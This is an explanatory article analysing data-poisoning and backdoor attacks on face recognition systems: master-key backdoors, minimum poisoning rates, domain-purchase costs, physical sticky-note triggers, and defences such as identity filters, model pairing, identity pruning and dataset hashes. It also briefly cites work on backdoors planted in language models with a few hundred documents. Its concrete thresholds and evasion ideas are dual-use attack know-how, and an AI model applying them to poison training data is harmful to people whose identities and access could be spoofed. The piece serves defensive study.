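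An open-set system has no list of training names to choose from, so these results don't carry over directly. Some later researchers kept the extractor but chose the attacker and victim in advance, so that the attacker matches the victim when wearing a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues point out that both people must then appear in the training data, which rules out most real victims.

### The master key

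*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a backdoor meant to let one attacker match every enrolled person, including people who enrol after the attack. The trigger is the attacker's own face, so the attacker doesn't have to wear anything special.

Their system runs two photographs through the same extractor and subtracts one list of features from the other, rather than comparing embeddings by angle. Two further layers turn the differences into a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as the same person. The network trains on pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. To insert the backdoor, the researchers took 1% of the pairs, replaced one photograph in each with a picture of the attacker, and labelled the pair "same person".

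They trained on about 2.9 million pictures from VGGFace2 and tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild and a collection of YouTube faces. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and that accuracy on ordinary pairs was 94%.

Guo, Tondi and Barni assume an attacker who runs the training program, such as a company that sells trained networks. VGGFace2 contains no pairs, so the program makes them from the identity labels. The result therefore doesn't show that poisoning 1% of VGGFace2 would let an attacker impersonate anyone.

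An attacker who controls only the images creates training examples that work against the backdoor as well as for it. Suppose the attacker's face makes up 1% of every person's folder. About 2% of the same-person pairs then match the attacker with the folder's owner, as intended. But the program also draws an equal number of different-person pairs, and about 2% of those pair the attacker with somebody from another folder, labelled "different". The network therefore gets about as many examples against the backdoor as for it. This comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment, but it suggests that the master key requires control of the training as well as the data.

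### Five extractors, poisoned through their data

Le Roux and colleagues ran the most thorough test of poisoning alone, in a study accepted at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Voth, Dane and colleagues had already built all-to-one backdoors in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (2025). The newer study shows that altering the training data is enough to create one in a feature extractor trained with a margin loss.

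The team trained five extractors of different designs on MS1MV2. For each poison-label backdoor, they picked one person in the dataset at random, sampled 5% of all the images, added the trigger to them and relabelled them as that person. They then put the trigger on photographs of two different people from separate test sets and checked whether the extractor matched them.

It did so for every pair, with all five extractors on all seven test sets, both for a small patch and for a faint wave pattern over the whole face. Ordinary accuracy showed little sign of the backdoor. MobileFaceNet, a compact extractor meant for phones, scored 99.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild with the patch backdoor and 99.6% without it. On a harder benchmark, at a threshold that lets through one stranger in 10,000, it rejected 20.1% of genuine matches with the backdoor and 15.3% without it. Two of the other four extractors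 improved on the same measure, so a tester would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

Anyone who sorted the folders by size would have noticed the attack at once. It put five percent of MS1MV2, about 290,000 images, under one person, while the average person in the dataset has 68.

Clean-label poisoning doesn't leave a folder with unusually many images, but it worked much less well. With the patch, attack success stayed below 8% for four extractors, and the fifth lost a good deal of its normal accuracy. With the wave pattern, success ranged from 6% to 84% depending on the extractor and test set, and one extractor failed to train properly.

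A third trigger, a patterned mask, reached 100% with clean labels on MobileFaceNet, the only extractor the team tried it on. The poisoned training data may have contributed little to this result, because the pattern was calculated on clean extractors to affect their output strongly. A similar mask from another attack made strangers match at least 99.5% of the time on clean extractors.

### Why a master face fails

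Le Roux and colleagues tried to make a master-face backdoor, which would not need an insider to enrol with the trigger. They again put the trigger on 5% of the images, but this time they randomly shuffled the identity labels, hoping that faces with the trigger would end up close to everyone's.

The attack didn't work. Its highest success rate on any test set was 15.2% with the wave pattern and about 10% with the patch. Even these figures overstate its effect, because they come from the weakest of the five extractors, which already misjudged about 7% of ordinary pairs on the test set that gave 15.2%. With the three most accurate extractors, the success rate was 0.1% or less.

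The geometry of the embedding space probably explains the failure. Training spreads the centres of the people in the dataset over a sphere in 512 dimensions. If the spread is even, then for any embedding $z$ of length 1 and centres $c_1,\dots,c_n$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z\cdot c_j)^2=\frac{1}{512}$$

and the typical cosine between $z$ and a centre is $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.04. That corresponds to an angle of around 87 degrees, whereas a person's own photographs lie about 30 degrees from their centre. An embedding can be near a few people or far from all of them, but no point on the sphere is near everybody. Real centres are not perfectly even, and a poorly trained extractor leaves them more bunched, which fits the pattern in the results. The network that Guo, Tondi and Barni attacked has extra layers after the comparison, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

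Shuffling the labels may also lead the network to give all triggered faces much the same embedding, because random labels can't be predicted and training therefore doesn't reward telling those faces apart. When tested as all-to-one backdoors, extractors trained with shuffled labels matched strangers with the trigger in 95.5% to 100% of pairs. An attacker might therefore not need to put all the poisoned images under one name. In a complete system, however, the effect disappeared when the trigger was a patch. With MobileFaceNet, strangers with the trigger matched 2.4% of the time, compared with 2.1% for strangers without it.

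### From the extractor to the office door

The patch backdoor on a poisoned extractor works on every pair when researchers feed in tidy, aligned faces. At a real door, the face has to get through the detector, the alignment step and the antispoofer first. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 complete systems from two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors, with one poisoned network at a time. They define the survival rate as

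$$S = D \times A \times M$$

where $D$ measures how reliably the detector finds faces with the trigger, $A$ is the share of those faces that the antispoofer accepts, and $M$ is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that match. For the patch on a poisoned MobileFaceNet, this gives $0.990\times0.205\times0.978$, or 19.8%.

The January 2026 version of the paper lists 96.0% as the rate at which the unpoisoned antispoofer rejects live faces without a trigger. This must be the acceptance rate, as the July 2025 version labels it. An antispoofer that rejected 96% of live faces would be useless, and this one judged 95.3% of images correctly in its own test.

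These results are for one of the 20 systems. The rows with a poisoned antispoofer use spoofed faces, and all the others use live ones.

| Poisoned network | Trigger | Accepted by antispoofer | Different people match | Survival rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 96.0% | 3.7% | – |
| Extractor | Patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Mask | 20.4% | 97.9% | 19.7% |
| Extractor | Wave pattern | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
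| Antispoofer | Patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Antispoofer | Wave pattern | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Detector (false face) | Patch | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Patch | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |

The antispoofer stops about four in five faces with a patch, although it was not designed to detect backdoors. This is presumably because a digitally pasted patch resembles the printed and replayed faces that the antispoofer has learned to reject. Both antispoofers in the study were fairly simple, so a commercial product could do better or worse.

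The wave pattern has by far the highest survival rates, but it is poor evidence about poisoned extractors. When only the antispoofer is poisoned, the clean extractor still matches 89.6% of triggered strangers. Poisoning the extractor raises that to 95.3%. The comparison is rough because one result uses spoofed faces and the other live ones, but most of the effect seems to come from laying the same strong pattern over two faces. The pattern would also be very hard to wear. The patch gives a much cleaner comparison, with 2.9% of strangers matching on a clean extractor and 97.8% on a poisoned one.

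The survival rates could be different at a real door for two reasons. The tested system matches 3.7% of strangers without any trigger, which is far too many for a secure entrance. A stricter threshold would reduce that and probably the attack's success too, but the study doesn't measure by how much. The formula also counts the antispoofer only once. If enrolment uses the same check, the insider has to get past it as well, but may be able to try several times.

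Some products also reject poor-quality images. In a preliminary test with such a filter, the patch's survival rate was 51.3%, higher than without the filter. The filter alone can't explain the increase. It passed 90.3% of the triggered faces, so if the antispoofer accepts 20.5% of all triggered faces, it can accept at most about 23% of those that passed, but the table for this test gives 59.4%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, so the result shows little about quality filters.

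### Poisoned detectors and antispoofers

In this system, poisoning the detector was more useful to the attacker than poisoning the extractor, even though a detector does not identify people. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the detector's training images.

One attack trains the detector to report a face wherever the trigger appears. The system then crops the trigger and passes it to a clean extractor, which produces nearly the same embedding every time, so anyone carrying the trigger matches an insider who enrolled with it. The survival rate was 32.5% with a solid patch and 58.1% with a half-transparent one. In tests with the pattern printed on paper and held up to a camera, the survival rate was above 95% when insider and attacker used the same printed pattern, the best physical result in the study.

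The other attack makes the detector put the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. The alignment step then produces a crooked face unlike those in the extractor's training data, and crooked faces of different people often match each other. The attack worked in stored images, but in front of a camera the landmarks flickered between the right and wrong positions, and the team didn't calculate a survival rate.

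A poisoned antispoofer accepts spoofed faces that carry the trigger. When tested alone, it accepted them almost every time. Inside the full face recognition system, a patch trigger got only 43.3% of spoofed faces through, compared with 18.8% without a trigger. Another trigger, a finely calculated pattern, stopped working altogether in the system, perhaps because face alignment destroyed its details.

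The survival rate understates how useful a poisoned antispoofer is to an attacker, because it measures how often two strangers match, which the antispoofer doesn't affect. A more obvious attack would be to hold up a printed photograph of an enrolled employee with the trigger on it. The extractor should match the photograph to the employee, so the antispoofer would be the only obstacle. This attack would not need an insider. Le Roux and colleagues didn't measure it as a complete attack, but it seems worth testing given the acceptance rates in the table.

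### A sticky note in front of a camera

Most of these experiments add triggers to stored images. Le Roux and colleagues also tested the extractor backdoor physically, using an ordinary beige sticky note as the trigger. They poisoned a MobileFaceNet with pictures of the note, and the trigger worked every time on stored images. Ten people then held up the note in front of a webcam, nine times over two days, and the team compared different people's pictures.

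The survival rate was about 70% among pictures taken on the same day and about 20% between pictures from different days. The team attributes the drop to changes in lighting and other conditions. An insider normally enrols once and the attacker arrives later, so the attacker could expect a rate closer to 20%.

Both numbers are rough because each day produced only a little over 50 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a result of 70% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The range is wider than that because the pairs were made from the same ten people and so are not independent. An attacker who can try several times at an unattended door would succeed more than 20% of the time, but the extra attempts would probably help less than independent ones, since lighting that spoils one attempt is likely to spoil the next.

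The note also stopped working when a hand covered two or more of its sides, when someone crossed it out with a pen, or when it was squeezed so that light fell on it unevenly. The backdoor apparently depends on clean edges and a large plain area. Still, a real note got past the antispoofer far more often than the digital patch did on the same type of system. Tests with digital patches may therefore overstate how well the antispoofer protects against real objects.

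### What the insider changes

An all-to-one backdoor mainly lets the person who enrols with the trigger share their access, since that person can already open the door. The system would log everyone who uses the backdoor under that person's name, which gives investigators an obvious suspect. The attack could still be worthwhile where one person's access is valuable to many others, as at a border gate or on a shared account.

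But a criminal with an insider's help may not need to poison any training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents FIBA, an attack in which the insider enrols wearing a pattern computed to dominate the output of an unpoisoned feature extractor. Anyone else who wears the pattern then matches the insider. The paper calls backdoor attacks through training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know nothing about the system and can't change the training data of a model that somebody else has already trained.

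When Le Roux and colleagues reproduced FIBA, its survival rate was 23.6% on the system in the table, slightly above the 19.8% for a poisoned extractor with a patch. They computed FIBA's pattern on separately trained extractors, so the attack worked without access to the target extractor. They conclude that poisoning the extractor gains an attacker little compared with FIBA.

Unlike FIBA, poisoning lets the attacker choose the trigger. FIBA needs a conspicuous computed pattern, while a poisoned extractor can respond to an ordinary object such as a sticky note, and Le Roux and colleagues expect poisoning to allow smaller and less noticeable triggers. A single poisoned dataset could also affect every product trained on it, but this advantage is limited because the attacker would still need an insider at each site, just as FIBA needs an insider to enroll with the pattern.

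The team's training method adds another uncertainty. They first trained a clean extractor and then continued training it on the poisoned data for 70 passes, whereas somebody who downloads a poisoned dataset would often train from scratch. The backdoor might be easier to add to a network that already handles faces well, because the poisoned images are then among the few it still gets wrong. In a separate experiment in the paper, networks trained from scratch learned the poisoned identity faster than ordinary identities. So backdoors don't require starting from a clean extractor, but the poisoning rates that follow come from continued training.

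### How many poisoned images were enough

Le Roux and colleagues looked for the minimum poisoning rate by lowering it step by step for one combination, a poison-label patch backdoor in MobileFaceNet. The middle columns of this table are calculated from the 5.82 million images in MS1MV2 and training batches of 1,024.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Average per batch | Attack success on seven test sets |
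|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | about 291,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 1% | about 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | about 29,000 | 5 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | about 5,800 | 1 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | about 2,900 | 0.5 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | about 580 | 0.1 | 0.4–4.2% |

The backdoor works almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.05% and is absent at 0.01%. The threshold lies somewhere between those rates, and nobody has published a measurement in that range. The backdoor did slightly worse at 0.1% than at 0.05%, so results evidently vary from one training run to another.

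Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgets the trigger. During training, the software processes images in groups called batches and adjusts the network after each one. If several batches in a row contain no poisoned image, those adjustments may erase what the network had begun to learn about the trigger. The researchers put the minimum at about one poisoned image per batch, but their own results show that fewer can be enough. At 0.05%, around 60% of batches would contain no poisoned image, and the network still learned the backdoor. At 0.01%, about 90% would contain none. If forgetting explains the failure at 0.01%, a network can retain the trigger across a gap of one or two batches, but not across ten.

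### What $1,000 buys in VGG Face

Carlini and colleagues' prices for lapsed domains can be used to estimate whether a given budget would be enough to reach this threshold. The estimate below combines figures from two studies, and no one has run the attack.

VGG Face lists 2.6 million images, so 0.05% is 1,300 images and 0.01% is 260. In 2023, $1,000 would have bought control of about 4,400 images. By image count alone, that is more than three times the 0.05% rate that worked.

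But the buyer can't change the labels, and the experiment put every poisoned image under a single name. A person in VGG Face has about 1,000 images. Replacing all of them would give a poisoning rate of only 0.04%, between the rate that worked and the one that failed. In 2022, just 3.7% of the dataset's images were on expired domains, which comes to 37 for an average person, or about 0.001% of the dataset. Even buying the domain of a large fan site that had supplied a quarter of one actor's pictures would only bring the attacker up to the rate at which the backdoor failed. So somebody who can only buy domains probably couldn't carry out the attack as tested.

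Shuffled labels may offer a way around this. An attacker with 4,400 images under hundreds of different names could put triggered pictures of strangers at all the addresses, which is roughly what Le Roux and colleagues did when they tried to make a master face. The poisoning rate would be 0.17%, but the team reports results for shuffled labels only at 5%, about 30 times higher, and even at that rate the patch version failed inside a complete system. A threshold measured with all the images under one label may not apply when they are spread across many.

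Small datasets seem more exposed if an extractor is trained on them alone. In FaceScrub, 0.05% of the dataset is about 54 images, and the average celebrity has around 200. In PubFig, it is 29 images, and the average person has nearly 300. An attacker who found one lapsed domain with many pictures of the same person might control enough images to reach 0.05%. But hardly anyone would train an extractor on so few images without adding a larger dataset, which would lower the poisoning rate.

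Someone who publishes an altered copy of a dataset faces none of these limits. Reaching 0.05% of MS1MV2 would mean relabeling about 2,900 images, which a short script can do for free. The folder that received them would be more than 40 times the average size, so the attacker would be relying on nobody checking.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

All the face experiments that lowered the poisoning rate used one dataset of a fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned images fell together. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the number matters.

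For language models, there is evidence that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionately more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a simple backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

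Face recognition models could behave differently. If an extractor forgets the trigger between batches, the attack depends on how often poisoned images come up. That frequency depends on their share of the dataset and on the batch size, which the attacker doesn't choose. The tasks also differ, since the language models had to connect a rare phrase with nonsense text, while the extractor has to override strong evidence that two faces belong to different people.

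For VGG Face, it hardly matters whether success depends on the share of poisoned images or their number, because the dataset is about half the size of MS1MV2. One person's 1,000 images fall between the amounts that failed and succeeded by either measure (0.01% to 0.05%, or 580 to 2,900 images).

The two readings give very different estimates for WebFace42M, which has 42.5 million images. If the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images, an attacker needs roughly 4,000 to 21,000 of them. If it depends on the number, the same 580 to 2,900 would be enough, and following Le Roux and colleagues' advice to train on large datasets would give little protection through size alone. Either way, an average person in WebFace42M has about 21 images, so an attacker who can only replace pictures under one ordinary name would have far too few.

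## Has a public face dataset been poisoned, and how could one tell?

Experiments show how many altered images a backdoor needs, but not whether anyone has planted one in a dataset that people use. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues searched two collections of captioned images, CC-3M and LAION-400M, for real cases of split-view poisoning and found none, but neither collection is a face dataset.

### The search for a real attack

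The team looked for signs of a takeover by finding domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. It used public registration records to find when each domain was last purchased. Either change alone usually has an innocent explanation, since websites resize their pictures and companies sell their domains.

A cryptographic hash detects every change to an image file, including harmless re-encoding. Comparing images by visual similarity ignores most harmless changes, but it can miss a malicious change that keeps the new picture close to the old one. This matters for face datasets because a portrait with a small patch added in one corner is still almost the same picture.

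The researchers had the original files for CC-3M. Among domains with more than ten images, they found only one with both signs when they compared images by similarity. A squatter had bought that domain, and it returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing hashes turned up two more domains, but in both cases the registration had lapsed without a change of owner, and the site had re-encoded its images.

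For LAION-400M, the researchers had only embeddings of the original images, computed by a general image model. They compared these with their downloads from April and August 2022. By this measure, about 183 million images on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had changed by August. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their first owner or were up for sale, and none looked malicious.

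This is fairly good evidence against a large takeover in either collection before the autumn of 2022. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because the CC-3M search left out domains with ten images or fewer, and an attacker targeting one person's folder might choose such a domain. It is no evidence against altered copies, dishonest annotators or pictures uploaded before collection, since none of these involves a new domain owner. Somebody could repeat the search for FaceScrub and PubFig, whose lists include hashes of the original images. For VGG Face, they would need an old download for comparison.

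Someone might also find a backdoor in a finished model, but only if they know how to look. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) write in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* that without thorough detection methods, one can only speculate about whether such attacks have already happened.

### Accidental errors hide deliberate ones

Deliberate errors in a face dataset would be mixed in with far more accidental ones. *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* measures such errors by having annotators sort 3.7 million images from MS-Celeb-1M and 2.7 million from MegaFace into correct, doubtful and wrong. The doubtful images can be counted as correct or wrong, so the results are ranges, but the paper concludes that face datasets of more than a million images typically contain over 30% noise. After cleaning, 1.76 million of the MS-Celeb-1M images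 (48%) and 1.5 million of the MegaFace images (56%) remained.

At a noise rate of 30%, the original MS-Celeb-1M would contain about three million bad images. The smallest successful poisoning by Le Roux and colleagues used about 2,900 images, about a thousandth as many.

Cleaned versions of face datasets have fewer errors, but Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) still found plenty when they audited MS1MV3, a cleaned version from 2019, in *Different Defects, Different Effects*. Their software flagged about 51,000 images as not showing a real person, such as cartoons, paintings and statues. It also found 1,887 people whose pictures were split between two or more identity labels. At the setting that worked best for training, it flagged 800,000 images, or 15% of the dataset, as near-duplicates of another picture in the same folder. These counts come from automatic detectors, so some of the flagged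 images will be fine.

Dias and colleagues were not looking for poisoned images. But if tens of thousands of cartoons and statues can remain in a training dataset for seven years, probably nobody has studied the pictures closely enough to notice a few thousand odd ones.

Looking once at every image in MS1MV3 would take one person about 5,200 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. This estimate is based on an experiment in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, in which each volunteer could answer just over 1,000 yes-or-no questions an hour. The experiment's more accurate method, in which volunteers drew a box around the right face, ran at 180 to 300 faces an hour and would take 17,000 to 29,000 hours.

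### What identity filters catch, and what they miss

Curators therefore leave most of the checking to software. FaceScrub's curators published an automatic cleaning method in 2014, and the software used to clean WebFace42M keeps only the largest group of similar faces under each name.

A filter like WebFace42M's should catch the attack that worked best in experiments. In the poison-label attacks, one person's folder was filled with photographs of thousands of strangers, each with a small patch. A clean extractor mostly ignores the patch, so the strangers' embeddings would be widely scattered, while the real person's photographs would form one tight group. The filter would keep that group and delete the rest.

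A poisoned photograph is harder to detect when it shows the right person with a small trigger. The face matches the label and the embedding barely moves, so an identity filter is unlikely to remove the picture. Image quality checks may not remove it either. Dias and colleagues, for example, deliberately kept partly covered faces because a useful extractor has to cope with them.

Fortunately, the poison that filters miss works badly. With correct labels, the patch backdoor mostly failed. The wave pattern sometimes did better, but it strongly shifts the embeddings that a clean extractor produces, so the altered photographs would probably form a second group within the folder. The largest-group rule would then drop them as long as they were in the minority. This is an inference from the published figures, and nobody appears to have tested it.

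The filter also depends on its extractor. If curators train that extractor on data that already contains the poison, it learns to place all faces with the trigger close together. The filter would then treat thousands of strangers as one person and might keep them as the largest group. There is no sign that this has happened, but the curators of WebFace42M began their cleaning with an extractor trained on MS1MV2.

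If an attacker alters a dataset after its curator has cleaned it and publishes the altered copy, the filter helps only if the person downloading the copy runs it again. Even a strict filter reduces accuracy very little. In *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, a network trained on the 1.76 million hand-cleaned images found the right person among a million strangers 70.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for one trained on all 8.6 million raw images. When Dias and colleagues removed 15% of MS1MV3 as duplicates, average accuracy went from 97.20% to 97.27%.

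### Triggers that are already in the pictures

An attacker may be able to poison a dataset by changing labels, without editing any images, because many ordinary photographs already contain objects that could serve as triggers.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* used new photographs of volunteers because its researchers knew of no public dataset in which the same object appears on many people. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) looked for existing examples in ImageNet and Open Images, two general collections of object pictures.

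Software by Wenger and colleagues builds a network of all the object classes in a dataset, linking two classes more strongly the more photographs they share. A good trigger is an object with strong links to many others. The software then picks a set of those other objects that rarely appear together, because overlaps would interfere with training. If the trigger is a pencil, the attacker relabels every picture of a desk or notebook that also contains a pencil and leaves the rest unchanged. Wenger and colleagues report that models trained on such data behave like models trained on photographs taken specially for the attack.

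The pencils are harmless until somebody changes the labels. The study didn't cover faces, but face datasets contain many sunglasses, hats and microphones, so the same approach might work there. Every image file would still match the curator's original, so a developer who compared only the images would find nothing wrong. Wenger and colleagues also say that backdoors using physical objects have evaded existing defences, most of which are designed for digitally added patterns. An identity filter should do better, because a relabelled photograph shows someone other than the person named on its label.

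### Checking a trained network

Most methods for finding backdoors were made for closed-set recognition. In activation clustering, a well-known example from 2018, a developer runs the training images through the trained network, records the activity in its inner layers, and looks at one class at a time. The images in a poisoned class tend to fall into two groups, because the network assigns some to the class based on their normal content and others based on the trigger.

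This method requires the training images, as Unnervik and colleagues point out, so it can't help someone who has downloaded only a model. It also assumes a fixed list of classes. A face extractor has such a list during training, and a developer who still has the dataset could treat each person as a class. But MS1MV3 would give 93,000 classes with about 55 images each. Many unpoisoned folders would also split in two, for instance when half the pictures show the person decades younger, so the developer could get thousands of false alarms.

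Unnervik (2024), in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, proposes a check that doesn't need the images. It models how the weights of clean networks are usually distributed and flags a network whose weights deviate from that distribution. The developer needs networks known to be clean, which are hard to find if everyone trains on the suspect dataset.

The same thesis also covers model pairing, which inspects each face as it arrives at the camera. Two extractors process the same photograph, and the system checks whether they agree. Their embeddings aren't directly comparable, since each network arranges faces in its own way, so a simple translation comes first:

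$$\hat e = W e_{\text{probe}} + c, \qquad s = \frac{\hat e\cdot e_{\text{ref}}}{\|\hat e\|\,\|e_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

$e_{\text{probe}}$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ are the two networks' embeddings of the photograph. The matrix $W$ and the list $c$ translate $e_{\text{probe}}$ into the second network's space, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and $e_{\text{ref}}$. Unnervik and colleagues chose $W$ and $c$ to maximize $s$ on part of a collection of 70,000 unlabelled faces. If a trigger then makes one network misidentify the person as somebody else, the embeddings match less closely and $s$ drops.

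They tested pairs made from two kinds of extractor, FaceNet and InsightFace, with backdoors that make one particular person pass for another. The result depends on how readily the system raises an alarm:

| Ordinary faces flagged | Triggered faces missed, average of ten set-ups | Range | Triggered faces flagged when neither network has a backdoor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 59% | 14–91% | 0% |
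| 1% | 22% | 0.6–49% | 0–4% |
| 5% | 4% | 0–13% | 13–31% |

Only the last setting catches nearly everything, and it would stop 500 honest travellers a day at a border gate that handles 10,000. The final column shows that even two clean networks often disagree about a face with a pattern pasted over it, so people with unusual glasses or face paint might be stopped more often than others.

The strict setting makes more sense at enrolment, when the insider behind an all-to-one backdoor has to show the trigger. A company can check one new employee in 20 a second time. Neither Unnervik and colleagues nor Le Roux and colleagues tested the method against all-to-one backdoors, though Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work.

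Le Roux and colleagues write that the method requires at least one network known to be clean. Unnervik and colleagues do not assume this, and their tests include pairs in which each network had a different backdoor. They accept that the check fails if both have the same backdoor, but consider this hard for an attacker to arrange because the networks can come from different suppliers. However, if two suppliers trained on the same poisoned copy of MS1MV2, both networks would learn the same trigger for the same person and give the same wrong answer, even if the attacker had not targeted either supplier. The networks therefore need to be trained on different images and come from different suppliers. Running two extractors also takes extra computing power, which a small door camera may not have.

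### Limiting how much one label can do

Le Roux and colleagues recommend large datasets with many people and an upper limit on the number of images per person. The reasoning is simple. Their backdoor failed when 0.01% of the images carried the trigger, so a limit that keeps every folder at or below that share should stop an attack that relies on one label. For a dataset of $N$ images, the limit is $0.0001\,N$:

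| Dataset | Average images per person | Limit at 0.01% of the dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| CASIA-WebFace | 47 | 49 |
| VGG Face | about 1,000 | 260 |
| VGGFace2 | about 360 | about 330 |
| MS1MV2 | 68 | about 580 |
| WebFace42M | 21 | about 4,250 |

The 0.01% limit is far above the average folder size in MS1MV2 and WebFace42M and would probably remove few unpoisoned images there, but it would remove about three quarters of VGG Face. A limit this low is practical only for datasets with well over 10,000 people, because with fewer, the average person makes up more than 0.01% of the images. The 0.01% figure is based on only one extractor, one trigger and one batch size. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, WebFace42M would also need a limit of around 580 images, which is still far above its average folder size of 21.

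A second defence, Early Identity Pruning, works during training. Le Roux and colleagues developed it after Voth and colleagues, in their 2025 work on all-to-one backdoors, reportedly warned that no defence existed for open-set face recognition. The method relies on the fact that a network trained from scratch usually learns a poisoned identity sooner than an ordinary one, presumably because a patch is easier to learn than a face.

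The training software keeps count of how often the network names each person correctly. After 500 batches, it deletes the person with the best score from the training data and resets the counts. It does this again every 500 batches until ten people are gone. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest score, which must be a slip, since the text and the comments both describe removing the identity that the network learns fastest.)

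The team tested this on five extractors with one poisoned identity in the data. Attack success fell to zero by batch 3,000, which is just over half of one pass through MS1MV2 with batches of 1,024. The defence also removed nine innocent people from the training data, or around 600 of 5.8 million images if their folders were of average size. The extractors ended up about as accurate as normally trained ones.

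The method works only if the developer trains from scratch, since a network that already recognizes most of the faces would score well on thousands of unpoisoned identities from the start. A company that downloads a finished extractor can't use it. The poisoned identity must also stand out early in training. At the study's usual poisoning rate of 5%, it appears about 50 times in every batch. At 0.05%, it would appear about 250 times in the first 500 batches, compared with six for an average person, so it would probably still be among the first identities the network learns.

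### Poison spread over many labels

Both defences look for one suspicious identity, but an attacker may not need one. When Le Roux and colleagues shuffled the labels of the triggered faces, extractors still learned the backdoor. The poisoning rate was 5%, which in MS1MV2 would mean three or four wrong pictures in an average folder.

A limit of 580 images per person wouldn't affect those folders. Early Identity Pruning would also miss the attack, because no label becomes easier to learn when the trigger appears equally under all of them, and it would wrongly delete ten people. Activation clustering would have to find a group of three or four triggered pictures among about 70. If the attack also worked at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only about one folder in 30 would contain a triggered picture, so there would be no group to find.

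It isn't clear how serious this threat is, because the patch version failed inside a complete system even at 5%. The attacker might also compromise by using a few dozen labels, which is more than Early Identity Pruning removes and could keep each folder below a reasonable limit. We don't know whether a network would learn a useful backdoor that way, but any fair test of these defences should include this attack, since attackers can also read about the defences.

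Model pairing might detect poisoning even when both networks were trained on the same poisoned images, depending on how those images are labeled. When they are all labeled as one person, both networks learn the same wrong answer and agree, so the check raises no alarm. With shuffled labels, the two networks might identify faces with the trigger differently, and that disagreement could raise an alarm. Neither team has tested this.

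The identity filter detects this kind of poison best, although it is the oldest of these methods and wasn't designed for security. Nearly every triggered picture shows a different person from the other photographs in its folder, and a clean extractor can pick it out whether the folder has one such picture or a thousand. The developer has to run the filter on the exact copy they will train on, using an extractor trained on unrelated images.

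## How have curators proposed to protect their datasets, and who does it?

Curators and security researchers have proposed several ways to confirm that a downloaded file is the one the curator released, most of which use cryptographic hashes. None of these methods can show whether a photograph was poisoned before its release, because a hash computed from a poisoned photograph will still match it.

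### One photograph, from index to download

Take one of the 40 photographs on the fan site in the earlier example. A curator indexes it in 2014, and a stranger buys the site's domain in 2022. Carlini and colleagues recommend a check that would work as follows:

1. The curator's software downloads the photograph, a file of perhaps 80,000 bytes, and annotators confirm that it shows the actor.
2. The software runs the same bytes through SHA-256, a standard hash function. The output is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 letters and digits.
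3. The curator publishes one line for the photograph, with its address, identity label and hash.
4. In 2023 a student's download program fetches whatever the address now returns and computes the SHA-256 hash of that file, before any resizing or cropping.
5. The program compares the two hashes. If the stranger has replaced the photograph, they differ, and the program discards the file.

In the earlier notation, the curator publishes $h_i = H(x(u_i,t_i))$, and the program keeps a file only if

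$$H\bigl(x(u_i,\,t_i')\bigr)=h_i.$$

The stranger can't realistically craft a poisoned picture with the right SHA-256 hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do it, and a random file would match about once in $2^{256}$ attempts.

The curator has to hash the same bytes that the annotators saw. If the software downloads the picture again months later to compute the hash, and someone has replaced the picture in the meantime, the hash will match the replacement. The hash also covers only the picture, so anyone who distributes an altered copy of the list can move the picture to another identity label without changing its hash.

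A trusted third party with an early download can also supply the hashes. A laboratory with a 2016 copy of VGG Face could publish hashes for all 2.6 million images in about 83 megabytes, without sharing the photographs. Those hashes would protect the images as they were in 2016, including any that had already changed since the curators indexed them.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

Carlini and colleagues recorded which curators supplied hashes and then told the maintainers of the affected datasets about the attack. This table combines their findings before and after that disclosure:

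| Datasets | Content | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | Faces | Yes, added after the first release |
| FaceScrub | Faces | Yes |
| VGG Face | Faces | No |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | Captioned images | SHA-256, added after the disclosure |
| COYO-700M | Captioned images | Perceptual hashes only |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC (2023) | Images with web text | No |

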